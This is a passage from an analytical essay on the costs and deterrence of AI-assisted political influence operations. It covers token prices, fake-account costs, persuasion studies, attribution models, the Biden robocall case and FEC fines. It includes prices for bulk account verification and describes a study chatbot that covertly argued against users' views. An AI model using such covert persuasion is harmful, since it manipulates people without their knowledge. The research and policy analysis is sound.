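Model prices have fallen sharply since 2023. Musser used a GPT-4 price of $60 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By September 2026, American businesses were paying an average of 68 cents per million, down from $1.15 in March, according to data from the spending platform Ramp (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Some of that decline came from customers moving to simpler models, but companies have also cut prices, including an 80% cut by OpenAI on one model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

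At 68 cents per million tokens, 10 million posts would cost about $6,800, even if each used 1,000 tokens in prompts and rejected drafts. Paying people 44 cents per post to write them would cost $4.4 million.

Still, cheaper tokens matter less than this comparison makes it seem, because tokens were never the main expense. After a saving of about 30 cents, Musser's AI-assisted post still costs around 14 cents, of which a cent or so is for the model and the rest is the reviewer's pay. Text good enough to post without review would cut the cost much further.

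Models may well have reached that point for many uses. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to write fake news articles and social media posts about British elections, and most complied. Participants mistook text from two of the models, both from 2024 or shortly before, for human writing more often than they correctly identified text written by people. The researchers also compared the cost of producing ten articles a day, which was about $4,500 a month from a Chinese content service and 30 cents with Google's Gemini model.

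There is less evidence on how operators respond when writing gets cheaper. The best case so far is DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian influence operation. It copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines 22,889 of its articles from before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of the site's busier earlier months, the range of topics widened, and in a survey experiment the new articles were as persuasive as the old.

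In the running model, scale grows with 1/c², so a fall in cost of about 35%, from c = 10 to roughly 6.5, would produce a 2.4-fold increase. A fall to c = 2 would raise output 25-fold. However, DC Weekly is only one site, and its managers may have changed other things at the same time. It also started from copying, which was already nearly free, and the Burke Institute seems to have copied most of its articles too.

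### Accounts, staff and attention

An operation also has to pay for accounts, staff, and ways to reach an audience. Musser noted that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

Opening an account is cheap. Platforms usually require a code sent to a phone number, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell those codes in bulk. The average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 for a US number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.08 for a Russian one, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). A thousand US accounts would cost about $260 at that price, though the researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts worked only 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and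 15% for WhatsApp accounts.

AI can reduce the labour of running accounts once they exist, but it doesn't make SIM cards cheaper. A network of 1,140 accounts on X used generative AI to hold automated conversations, according to the Cambridge release. Verification codes cost much more where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, as in Japan ($4.93) and Australia ($3.24). An operator must also replace the accounts that platforms remove, and nobody seems to have good figures for that.

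Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor, list "ideologists", eight commentators and one bot-farm operator, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. The agency claimed that its bots posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. Each commentator would have had to type about 35,000 a day, so the process must have been almost entirely automated. At Musser's 44 cents each, the comments would have cost about $15 million to write. The agency may have exaggerated its own success, and the figures don't show how much of the work AI did.

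A newer leaked plan from the same agency, translated as *Projects 2026*, is much more modest. It sets monthly targets of 230 texts, 500 images and 300 social media posts for four fake think-tank websites. At the $15 an article that the Chinese service charges, 230 texts would cost less than $3,500 a month, so AI can't save this project much on writing. The plan also describes ongoing work on design, concealment and security, which probably takes up more of the staff's time than writing does.

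Other operations spend most of their effort on things a chatbot can't do. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, obtained documents from a Russian organisation known as the Company, which budgeted nearly $7.3 million for ten months of work in 2024. Its agents placed articles and videos, and also tried to push the United States and France out of Africa and drew up a scenario for a military takeover in Senegal. Even if AI wrote all its text for free, the Company's budget would presumably shrink only slightly.

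The largest cost is often getting people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought Facebook and Instagram adverts inviting people to talk to a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the model, so making the AI free would have cut the cost by little more than 1%. At that price, debating with 50,000 townspeople would cost $184,000 rather than $50, and most of them would never reply. When the researchers offered $1 to anyone who took part, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 wrote at least two messages.

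Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign adverts. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that adverts would keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, while chatbots would keep all of it. The median expert they consulted expected adverts to keep about 14%. At that rate, adverts would persuade a voter for about $7, making chatbots far more expensive.

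Paid television and online adverts are the clearest case where AI saves little, because campaigns still have to buy the slots. Campaigns use AI to draft scripts, generate images and voices, and turn one advert into hundreds of versions. *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, puts forecast advertising spending for the 2026 midterms at $10.4 billion to $10.8 billion. Political practitioners told Chen and colleagues that a thousand views of an online video advert cost about $50 in the 2024 election. At that price, an advert that costs $50,000 to make and gets 10 million views costs $550,000, so making it for nothing would save 9%. If every campaign produces more versions and bids for the same slots, airtime may become more expensive.

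In the running model, c is the combined cost of content, accounts, staff and distribution, so how far AI lowers c depends on how much of that cost was content. The shares below are illustrative.

| Campaign, starting from c = 10 | Content's share of the original cost | Share of the content cost that AI removes | New c | Best scale | Fine needed at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 10 | 100,000 | above $5m |
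| Paid television adverts | 10% | 80% | 9.2 | 118,000 | above $5.4m |
| Fake accounts that cost more to run than to write for | 40% | 70% | 7.2 | 193,000 | above $6.9m |
| Fake accounts where writing is most of the cost | 80% | 70% | 4.4 | 517,000 | above $11.4m |
| The same, with nobody reviewing the text | 80% | all of it | 2 | 2,500,000 | above $25m |

The 70% is close to Musser's best case for AI with human reviewers. c would therefore fall to 2 only if the campaign consisted mostly of writing and the AI worked without supervision. Networks of accounts that reply to strangers may come close to meeting both conditions, especially if AI also runs the accounts. Television campaigns don't, so lower costs alone probably don't justify much larger fines in a law aimed at undisclosed AI in television adverts.

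### Does AI also make each message worth more?

AI could also raise the benefit term, 200√s, by making messages more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, participants rated their agreement with a British policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

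The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

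In the model, if an operator replaced debaters with AI and kept all of that advantage, the value would rise from 200 to about 310. Because a higher value also makes more messages worth sending, the net gain at c = 10 would rise from $1 million to about $2.4 million, and the fine needed from $5 million to $12 million.

Two findings suggest a much smaller increase. The first is that the effect fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This matters little to an operator who reaches voters in the last week of a campaign, but one who wants to change a country's opinion of Ukraine for good would have to keep paying to reach the same people.

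People also rarely have persuasive conversations unless someone pays them to. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

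Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those effects would have been shifts of about 1 point (too small to distinguish from zero) and 21 points. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to create more openings for it. Those who encountered it more often were no more persuaded. People in the hidden-persuasion group were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

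This experiment best fits a company that secretly slants its own chatbot. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the persuasion subtle, and a company that trained its model to persuade might change more minds, at a greater risk of losing users. An operator with fake accounts can argue openly and hide only who it is. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot posing as a human was about as persuasive as one that admitted to being AI, so hiding the speaker's identity doesn't seem to make much difference to persuasion. But the operator still has to get strangers to talk to it, whereas the participants in the debater experiment were paid volunteers, whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

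AI therefore seems to raise the value of a message that someone reads and answers, without much increasing how many people do so. The model's square root probably overstates the benefit of sending more messages at large scales. An operator that has already reached everyone who will listen gains little by going from 100,000 messages to 2.5 million. Most of its benefit from cheaper AI is then the $800,000 it saves on the original messages, and the fine needed to deter it is closer to $9 million than to $25 million.

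## How does uncertain attribution shrink the expected penalty?

So far p, the probability that an operator pays the fine, has been a single number, usually 0.2. An operator pays only if someone notices the operation, investigators identify who ran it, a regulator or prosecutor proves the case in a jurisdiction that covers the operator, and the authorities collect the money. Each of these four steps has its own probability, given that the earlier ones succeeded, and p is the product of all four.

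Suppose people notice half of all operations, investigators identify the author in 60% of those, and the authorities prove half of the resulting cases and collect two thirds of the fines they win. The probability that an operator pays is then p = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.1, so nine operators in ten never pay, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many operations go unnoticed.

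Halving p from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the fine needed at c = 2, from $25 million to $50 million, as it did for the overstretched authority in the last section. The per-message fine that holds the operation at 100,000 messages also doubles, from $40 to $80. Under a $500,000 cap, the expected penalty is $50,000, a hundredth of the gain. The table shows how much this would change if one step always succeeded or always failed.

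| Change to the chain | p | Fine needed at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1 | above $50m |
| People notice every operation | 0.2 | above $25m |
| Investigators identify every author of a noticed operation | about 0.17 | above $30m |
| The authorities win every case | 0.2 | above $25m |
| The authorities collect every fine | 0.15 | above about $33m |
| The authorities can collect nothing | 0 | no fine is large enough |

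Perfect identification, which gets most of the attention, would help less here than detecting more operations or winning more cases, because the probability of identification is already 0.6, higher than the other two. The last row describes a foreign agency with no assets that authorities can reach.

The chain leaves out the losses operators suffer before any penalty. A party loses votes when a newspaper names it, and a defendant pays lawyers even if the jury acquits. The chain also uses the actual value of p, but deterrence depends on the operator's own estimate, which may be far too low.

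### Fines that arrive after the vote

Fines usually come months or years after the operation, but discounting alone makes a modest difference. If an operator values money two years away at about 17% less than money now, the $50 million fine has to rise to roughly $60 million to offset the delay.

The bigger problem is that the operator has the gain by then. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition of states facing a possible attacker, which attacks whenever the probability of retaliation is below its benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the cost of retaliation. That condition follows if retaliation also wipes out the benefit. With a late fine, the operator pays but keeps what it won, so only the fine can deter it.

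If the penalty also removed the $5 million gain, the fine needed to deter an operator would fall from $10 million to $5 million when the probability of being caught (p) is 0.5, but only from $50 million to $45 million when p is 0.1. Removing the gain therefore helps most against operators that the authorities usually catch. When the gain is an elected office, a fine can't remove it. Cancelling the election, as Romania did in 2024, can, but it does enormous harm to everyone else.

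Delay probably makes fines harder to collect too, because a campaign committee may have spent its money and closed by the time it is fined. Winning candidates can presumably raise money to pay a fine more easily than losing ones, so fines are the smallest burden for the campaigns that gained most from the breach.

### How sure does the accuser have to be?

Whether investigators have "identified" an author depends on what they want to do about it.

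| Response | Who decides | How sure they must be | What it costs the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | A platform or AI company | As sure as its own terms of use require | New accounts and lost time |
| Public statement | A government, company or research group | No legal standard, though a mistake damages its credibility | Reputation, if the operator has one to lose |
| Sanctions | Usually a government ministry | An administrative finding, which may rest on secret evidence | Access to assets and business in that country |
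| Civil penalty or damages | A court | More likely than not | Money, if anyone can collect it |
| Conviction | Usually a jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | A fine or prison |

Evidence that leaves an investigator 70% confident is enough to close an account and may win a civil case, but a criminal jury with the same confidence should acquit. OpenAI's view that the Burke Institute's promoters were "very probably" in Russia was enough for a ban, but it would not identify anyone a prosecutor could charge. Intelligence agencies may know who ran an operation but be unwilling to show a court how they know.

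Contractors make the gap wider. An investigator who finds the firm that ran the accounts still has to show who hired it, and that the client knew what the firm was doing. If investigators get past each intermediary 80% of the time, three intermediaries between the accounts and the client cut the chance of reaching the client roughly in half, so p falls from 0.1 to about 0.05 and the fine needed rises to nearly $100 million. If the party fined is an empty shell company, there is nothing to collect.

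This arithmetic leaves out the risk that intermediaries will expose the client. They keep invoices and emails, and each intermediary is another person or company that can talk to the authorities and often has good reason to. A client is safest behind contractors in a country whose courts won't help the authorities.

### Hiding behind other suspects

An operator can also escape punishment because investigators suspect somebody else. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this for cyberattacks. At most one of several potential attackers, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. A single defender doesn't see who attacked, or even whether an attack happened. It sees a signal that represents all its evidence, such as server locations and code style. Each attacker has a known probability of producing each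 signal, and one possible signal looks like normal activity. The defender then decides whom to punish, if anyone.

The attacker's gain from attacking, as a share of the penalty, is x. In the running model at c = 10, a gain of $1 million and a fine of $5 million give x = 0.2. The attacker goes ahead if attacking raises its chance of punishment by less than x. This is the same rule as in the earlier sections, in different units.

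The defender gets y for punishing a guilty party and y − 1 for punishing an innocent one. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and punishes a suspect only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. With y = 0.4, it has to be more than 60% sure.

The new result is that one attacker's behaviour changes the risk for all the others. In an example with invented numbers, a network of fake accounts turns up, and the evidence is twice as likely to appear if operator B ran it as if operator A did. If A and B are equally active, B is guilty with probability two thirds, and the defender punishes B. Now suppose A becomes four times as active as B. Given the same evidence, A is now guilty with probability two thirds, so the defender punishes A instead. B can then do more, which takes some suspicion off A. Baliga and colleagues prove that the process settles at a single equilibrium, in which all the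 attackers are at least as active as before.

Unlike the strain that new entrants put on an authority's staff, this effect would lower p even if staff were unlimited. It depends on how active operators are relative to one another. If cheaper AI doubled every operator's output, each would be about as suspect as before, but if it mostly helped a few noisy operators, quieter ones could hide behind them.

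#### Why better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in attribution always help deterrence, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks without making the culprits harder to tell apart. But detecting more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify can weaken it.

Suppose a defender notices 40% of A's operations and none of B's. Anything it notices must be A's, so A faces a 40% chance of punishment. A new tool then lets the defender notice 40% of B's operations too, but the evidence looks the same for both. If A and B are equally active, each noticed operation is equally likely to have come from either, so if the defender needs to be 60% sure, it punishes nobody. It notices twice as many operations but deters A less than before. In the full model, A would respond by attacking more, which would make it more suspect again, so punishment wouldn't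 stop altogether, but A would still face less of it.

Better forensic evidence can also shrink the expected penalty. Suppose the evidence points to an actor, B, in 100 cases, and B is guilty in 70 of them. A defender that punishes whenever it is at least 60% sure will punish B every time, wrongly in 30 cases. Now suppose a new forensic test proves B's guilt in 35 of the 70 cases where B is guilty. B is also guilty in 35 of the remaining 65 cases, but that is only 54%, so the defender no longer punishes B in any of them. The test is probably an improvement overall because it ends the wrongful punishments, but it also halves B's chance of being punished when guilty, which weakens deterrence.

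Baliga and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy that is not harsher after every attack and may be milder when the evidence is especially ambiguous. The defender would direct extra severity at the most deterrable adversaries, whose attacks are easy to attribute or who are especially sensitive to punishment, even if others are more aggressive. Among influence operators, domestic parties seem to fit that description much better than foreign intelligence services do.

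The model fits a state deciding whether to retaliate better than it fits a court, which can't lower its standard of proof just because a defendant seems deterrable. It fits a regulator fairly well, because regulators choose which cases to open, and one that fears losing in public may pursue only the certain ones.

#### Blaming the wrong party

Investigators have misattributed attacks before. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in military computer networks while the country was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018, American officials say, Russian military intelligence routed an attack on the Winter Olympics through North Korean addresses to shift the blame to North Korea.

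Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for a general audience, that answering every attack forcefully risks punishing the wrong actor and escalating into a much larger conflict. In an election, an official who wrongly announces that foreign bots are backing a political party may move more votes than the bots would have.

Errors also weaken deterrence directly, because an operator is deterred by how much running an operation raises its chance of a fine. If a party that ran no operation still had a 2% chance of a wrongful fine, running one would raise its risk from 0.02 to 0.1, a difference of 0.08. The fine needed at c = 2 would then be $62.5 million instead of $50 million. Baliga and colleagues also find that deterrence is stronger when a case goes undetected than when the wrong suspect is blamed, so missing a case can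 be better than misattributing it.

### Does AI make operators harder to identify?

AI removes some of the evidence investigators have relied on. Networks of fake accounts used to be recognizable because they posted identical text or made mistakes typical of speakers of another language. A chatbot can word every post differently, translate it fluently and keep up a separate persona for each account. Readers in the British study of election disinformation often took AI text for human writing, so tip-offs from the public about odd phrasing are probably less useful too.

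In terms of the imperfect-attribution model, signals from different operators start to look alike. Copying a known operator's style should also become easier. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are most likely to be mimicked if they are aggressive or if their attacks are easy to detect and attribute, which suggests that a familiar Russian network would be good cover for another operator.

AI also creates new evidence. An operator that uses a commercial chatbot gives the company a record of its work, including parts the public never sees, such as the reports that Russian operators wrote for their superiors with ChatGPT. Anthropic can likewise see the prompts that users send to Claude. Google and Meta run large platforms as well as AI models, so they can also see the accounts that spread the material and the payments for adverts.

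OpenAI could see what the Burke Institute's promoters typed but still couldn't fully establish who was behind it. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no such record. Even when a company is confident about who a user is, its evidence doesn't automatically reach a court, because someone has to request the logs and the user may be abroad.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of operations investigators could attribute before and after AI, so its net effect on attribution is uncertain. I suspect AI has made careless operators easier to identify and careful ones harder. If so, the probability of attribution has fallen most for well-resourced operators, who can afford to be careful and whom flat penalties already deterred least.

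#### What takedown counts cannot show

AI companies and platforms publish reports on the operations they disrupt, but the number of disruptions doesn't show what share of all operations they catch. Suppose a company reports 10 operations one year and 20 the next. If there were 50 operations in the first year, the share it caught rose from 20% to 50% if the total fell to 40, but dropped to 10% if the total grew to 200. Working out the first step of the chain requires that total, which can't be inferred from the count.

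Counts also depend on definitions and on choices about what to publish. One operator that comes back under new names can appear as several operations. The number of closed accounts doesn't measure how many people read them.

Unlike a fine, a takedown removes only the operator's accounts, which are cheap to replace, and lets it keep whatever it has gained. In the running model at c = 2, an operator that loses its whole network after sending 100,000 of a planned 2.5 million messages has sent only 4% of them but has already netted $1.8 million, or 36% of the $5 million, because the earliest messages are worth the most. Takedowns have to be very fast to make much difference to an operator like that, though they do more damage to one that spends months building an audience before it starts.

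### The Biden robocall in New Hampshire

One case went through nearly every step of the chain in public. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, 9,581 automated calls went to likely voters. A recorded message in a clone of President Biden's voice told them to "save your vote for the November election". Voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

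The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew AI tools, a New Orleans street magician. The magician used ElevenLabs software and sent back two recordings by 10:13. Kramer's father paid him $150. Kramer then sent a recording and a list of numbers to a firm called Voice Broadcasting, which placed the calls on Sunday evening through an affiliate, Life Corporation. Life Corporation passed them to phone carriers, including Lingo Telecom.

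Kramer also chose to have the caller ID show the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name. Kramer found her number in campaign finance filings. Anyone who trusted the caller ID would have blamed Sullivan, who spent that evening and the next day trying to correct the message.

#### How investigators found Kramer

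Investigators traced the call to Kramer in less than three weeks, although he had told the magician that nobody could because the number was false. Sullivan complained to the state's attorney general on Monday morning. By 31 January, an industry group that traces illegal calls had identified Lingo as the carrier for some of the calls. Lingo identified Life, which named Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer, in a 7 February reply to an FCC subpoena. The magician told the press on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

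The use of AI barely affected the tracing. A security company identified the software that made the voice, but call records and subpoenas led to Kramer. The contractors were American businesses that kept files and needed to stay on good terms with the regulator, so each one identified the next. An operator that hired firms in an uncooperative country could have prevented investigators from tracing the calls past Lingo.

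It was also unclear at first whether Kramer had a client. Kramer had done other work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but said that Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls and that nobody else had commissioned them.

#### The carrier's settlement

Lingo's breach was technical, and it neither ran nor paid for the operation. US carriers must rate each call by how much they know about the caller, and Lingo gave 3,978 of the calls the highest rating. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024), the company had relied on a certificate from Life, a customer of 16 years, and hadn't checked whether Life's own customers had a right to the number.

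The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million in May 2024. In August, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, or about $250 for each wrongly rated call, and to appoint a compliance officer and follow a detailed compliance plan.

Lingo had stronger reasons to settle than the fine. In February, the FCC had announced that other carriers could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it didn't deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours, which could have put the company out of business. Lingo maintained that it had followed the rules and had no part in making the calls (Fortune, 2024).

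#### The fine on Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It set a base fine of $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had individually verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. This is a heavy per-violation penalty. Spread over all 9,581 calls, it comes to about $626 each, compared with the $80 a message that would hold the running model's operator to its old scale at p = 0.1. Had the FCC counted every call, the fine would have been about $19 million.

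The FCC had already fined political robocallers twice, $10 million in 2020 and $5 million in 2023, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Those fines evidently didn't deter Kramer. That isn't surprising if Kramer believed the calls were untraceable, because the expected penalty would then have seemed zero, whatever the size of the fine.

Kramer said he wanted to show the danger of AI in politics and bring about regulation. By that account, getting caught was part of the benefit, and in February 2024 the FCC did confirm that existing limits on artificial voices in calls cover AI-generated ones. But Kramer texted the magician "shhhhhhh" when the story broke, and asked for their emails to be deleted, which is hard to reconcile with wanting attention.

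#### The acquittal and the civil judgment

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*).

Kramer admitted arranging the calls and the recording was undisputed, so attribution was not at issue. The case still failed at the proof step. The defence argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary, which the national party had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll. It also argued that the message never named Biden and that he wasn't a declared candidate in that primary.

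Kramer did lose a civil case. The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call sued him and the companies. The companies settled. Kramer never responded, so the court treated the allegations against him as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the acquittal did not bar the civil claims because they rested on different statutes and required only a preponderance of the evidence.

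The three voters were each entitled to $500 under federal law and $2,000 under state law. The magistrate judge recommended tripling those amounts because Kramer had acted knowingly, which brought the award to $7,500 each, or $22,500 in total. All three had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway. If every call had led to a $7,500 award, the total would have been about $72 million, but victims of an influence operation rarely have reason to sue, and most never learn that they were targets. The court also banned Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. The ban could matter more than the money because violating an injunction is contempt of court.

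#### Has Kramer paid?

When the FCC imposed the fine, its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, promised that "we will find you, and you will pay" (Bloomberg Law, *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine Against Biden Robocaller*, 2024). In December 2025, Kramer was still refusing to pay it and said he would not pay the $22,500 either (Insurance Journal, 2025).

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) that FCC fines of this type create no obligation to pay, so a recipient can legally refuse. The FCC can't seize anything or hold an unpaid fine against the recipient in its other proceedings, and no interest builds up. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury, which owes the FCC's findings no deference, and the department can choose not to sue. AT&T and Verizon, the companies in that case, had paid their fines before challenging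 them.

The ruling probably lowers p for others too. The Congressional Research Service writes in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) that companies may now be more willing to refuse payment, and that the Justice Department could decline cases because it lacks resources or has other priorities. It adds that firms will still weigh legal costs and their reputation, so many may go on paying. An individual who publicly calls the penalty unjustified has much less to lose by waiting than a company like Lingo, which has to deal with the FCC every year.

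In the illustrative chain, an operator whom investigators have identified still has only a one-in-three chance of paying (0.5 × 2/3), so the expected penalty from a $6 million fine is $2 million. Kramer's actual odds of paying depend on whether the Justice Department sues before the end of September 2029, whether a second jury sees the calls differently from the first, and whether he has $6 million.

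## What does US campaign finance enforcement show about fixed fines?

A telephone regulator fined Kramer, but the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which Congress created in 1974 after campaign fundraising scandals, regulates money in federal elections. The political committees it oversees register with it and publish regular accounts, and most expect to be around for the next election, so they are much easier to identify and fine than a foreign propaganda contractor. If modest fines deter anyone in politics, they should deter these committees. The fines seem to have deterred late paperwork, but they have been much less effective against illegal money.

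### How the FEC fines people

For a serious breach, such as a donation above the legal limit, enforcement usually starts with a complaint from an opponent, a party or a member of the public. The FEC's lawyers assess the complaint and recommend whether to proceed. The Congressional Research Service explains that at least four of the six commissioners must agree before the FEC can take any substantive action. No party may hold more than three seats, so one party can never act alone.

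The FEC also can't order anyone to pay for a breach of this kind. It negotiates a "conciliation agreement", in which the accused accepts a penalty. If the talks fail, it has to sue and prove the whole case in federal court. The FEC has been in this position since the 1970s, and the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling put the FCC in much the same one.

Carroll (1996), in *When Congress Just Says No*, a law-review note on deterrence in federal election law, sets out the maximum civil penalties of the time. A court could impose $5,000 or the amount involved, whichever was greater, and twice that if the breach was knowing and wilful. The maximum was therefore fixed only when $5,000 or less was involved, and above that it grew with the breach. But these penalties were low for an offence that often goes unpunished. A donor who knowingly and wilfully gave $100,000 too much and had a one-in-five chance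 of being fined faced an expected penalty of $40,000 at most.

Settlements tend to be below the maximum fine because the accused can refuse them. Suppose a committee accepted $50,000 by mistake, and a court could fine it at most $50,000. If the committee thinks there is a 30% chance that the FEC would sue, and a two-thirds chance that the FEC would then win the maximum, refusing to settle would cost it $10,000 on average, plus some legal fees. It therefore has little reason to settle for much more than that. Most of the accused do settle, and Carroll suggests that they want to avoid legal costs, a public trial and the risk of a larger penalty.

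### Fines for late reports

Committees must regularly report what they raise and spend. Since July 2000, the FEC has fined committees that file late through a separate Administrative Fines Program. It sets each fine with a published formula based on how much money the committee handled in the reporting period and how often it has been late before. The committee can contest the fine but can't negotiate it.

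The share of reports filed late fell from 20% in 1997–98 to 18% in 1999–2000 and 15% in 2001–02, according to the FEC's *Revisions to Administrative Fines Program Approved* (2003). If committees had kept filing late at the 1997–98 rate, they would have filed about 1,700 more late reports in 2001–02. The figures below also draw on an earlier FEC release, *Administrative Fine Program Continues to Influence Filings* (2001).

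| Reports | Late in 1997–98 | Late in 1999–2000 | Late in 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| Mid-year reports (1997, 1999, 2001) | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Monthly reports, February to October (1998, 2000, 2002) | 14% | 14% | 6% |
| Quarterly and election reports (1998, 2000, 2002) | 23% | 20% | 18% |

The drop in late mid-year reports looks most like an effect of the fines, because lateness held steady until the programme began and then halved. Quarterly reports, which make up most of the total, improved less.

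The fines were small. By March 2003, the FEC had published over 500 cases and collected over $700,000, or about $1,400 a case. Three features probably made such small fines matter. The FEC knows which committees owe a report and when each report arrives, so it doesn't depend on complaints. A formula replaces negotiation, which makes decisions quicker. The fine also rises with the committee's activity, so a national party can't treat a fine sized for a local club as a routine expense. In 2003, the FEC changed the formula to reduce fines for committees that handled less than $50,000 in the period.

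The committee also gains little by filing late, usually a few days of its treasurer's time. The exception is a report due just before an election, when a delay could keep an awkward donor's name out of the news until after the vote. The FEC treats those reports more strictly and considers them not filed if they haven't arrived by four days before the election.

Even so, detection did not always lead to a fine. Committees filed 5,129 late reports in 2001–02 alone, about ten times the number of cases the FEC had published since the programme began. Some cases were presumably still in progress, and one case may have covered several reports, but it looks as though only around one late report in ten had led to a fine. The expected penalty may therefore have been nearer $140 than $1,400. Either that was enough to make treasurers file on time, or they overestimated the risk.

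The fines may also explain only part of the improvement. This is a before-and-after comparison with no group of committees exempt from the fines, and large committees, other than those for the Senate, had to start filing electronically at about the same time. In 2002, electronic filers were late with 9% of quarterly and election reports, compared with 30% for paper filers. If the committees that filed on paper in 2002 had also been late with 30% of their reports in 1998, the whole improvement since then would have come from the electronic filers, whose late rate would have halved from about 18%. The electronic filers faced both the fines and the new system, so the figures can't separate the two effects.

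The same approach could plausibly work for some AI rules, such as a duty to file a copy of every synthetic advert with a regulator by a set date. It wouldn't work for covert operations, because the people running them wouldn't file anything.

### "What is the fine?"

Carroll's note opens with a story told in 1994 by Lawrence Noble, then the FEC's general counsel. A campaign asks its lawyer about something it wants to do. The lawyer says it's illegal and the FEC will pursue them after the election. Someone asks, "What is the fine?" Even if the answer is $20,000, that person thinks, "But this action will win the election". The next day, the campaign calls the lawyer to report what it has just done.

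This is one official's account of a typical conversation and doesn't show how often it happens. It does match the behaviour the model predicts when an operator's gain is much larger than the expected penalty. The timing also helps the campaign. Carroll points out that $10,000 two weeks before an election may decide the result, which would make it worth far more to the campaign than a $20,000 penalty afterwards.

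The penalties were small when Carroll wrote. In 1986 the FEC reached 174 settlements that averaged under $1,700. Its agreements in 1991 and 1992 totaled about $789,000, roughly 0.1% of the $680 million that congressional candidates spent on the 1992 elections. The FEC then began to focus on more serious cases, and the average settlement rose to nearly $16,000 in 1994, though one $550,000 settlement with the brokerage Prudential Securities made up a third of that year's total.

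Carroll also tried to estimate the probability of punishment. In 1991–92 there were 361 settlements and at least 527,000 contributions, or one settlement for every 1,460. Carroll concedes that this ratio may mislead, because nobody knows how many of the contributions were illegal and many of the settlements concerned other breaches. The case that the FEC deterred too little rests more on the incentives, and on the fact that two decades of enforcement hadn't reduced public cynicism about campaign money. The cynicism is weak evidence, since people have many other reasons to be cynical about politics.

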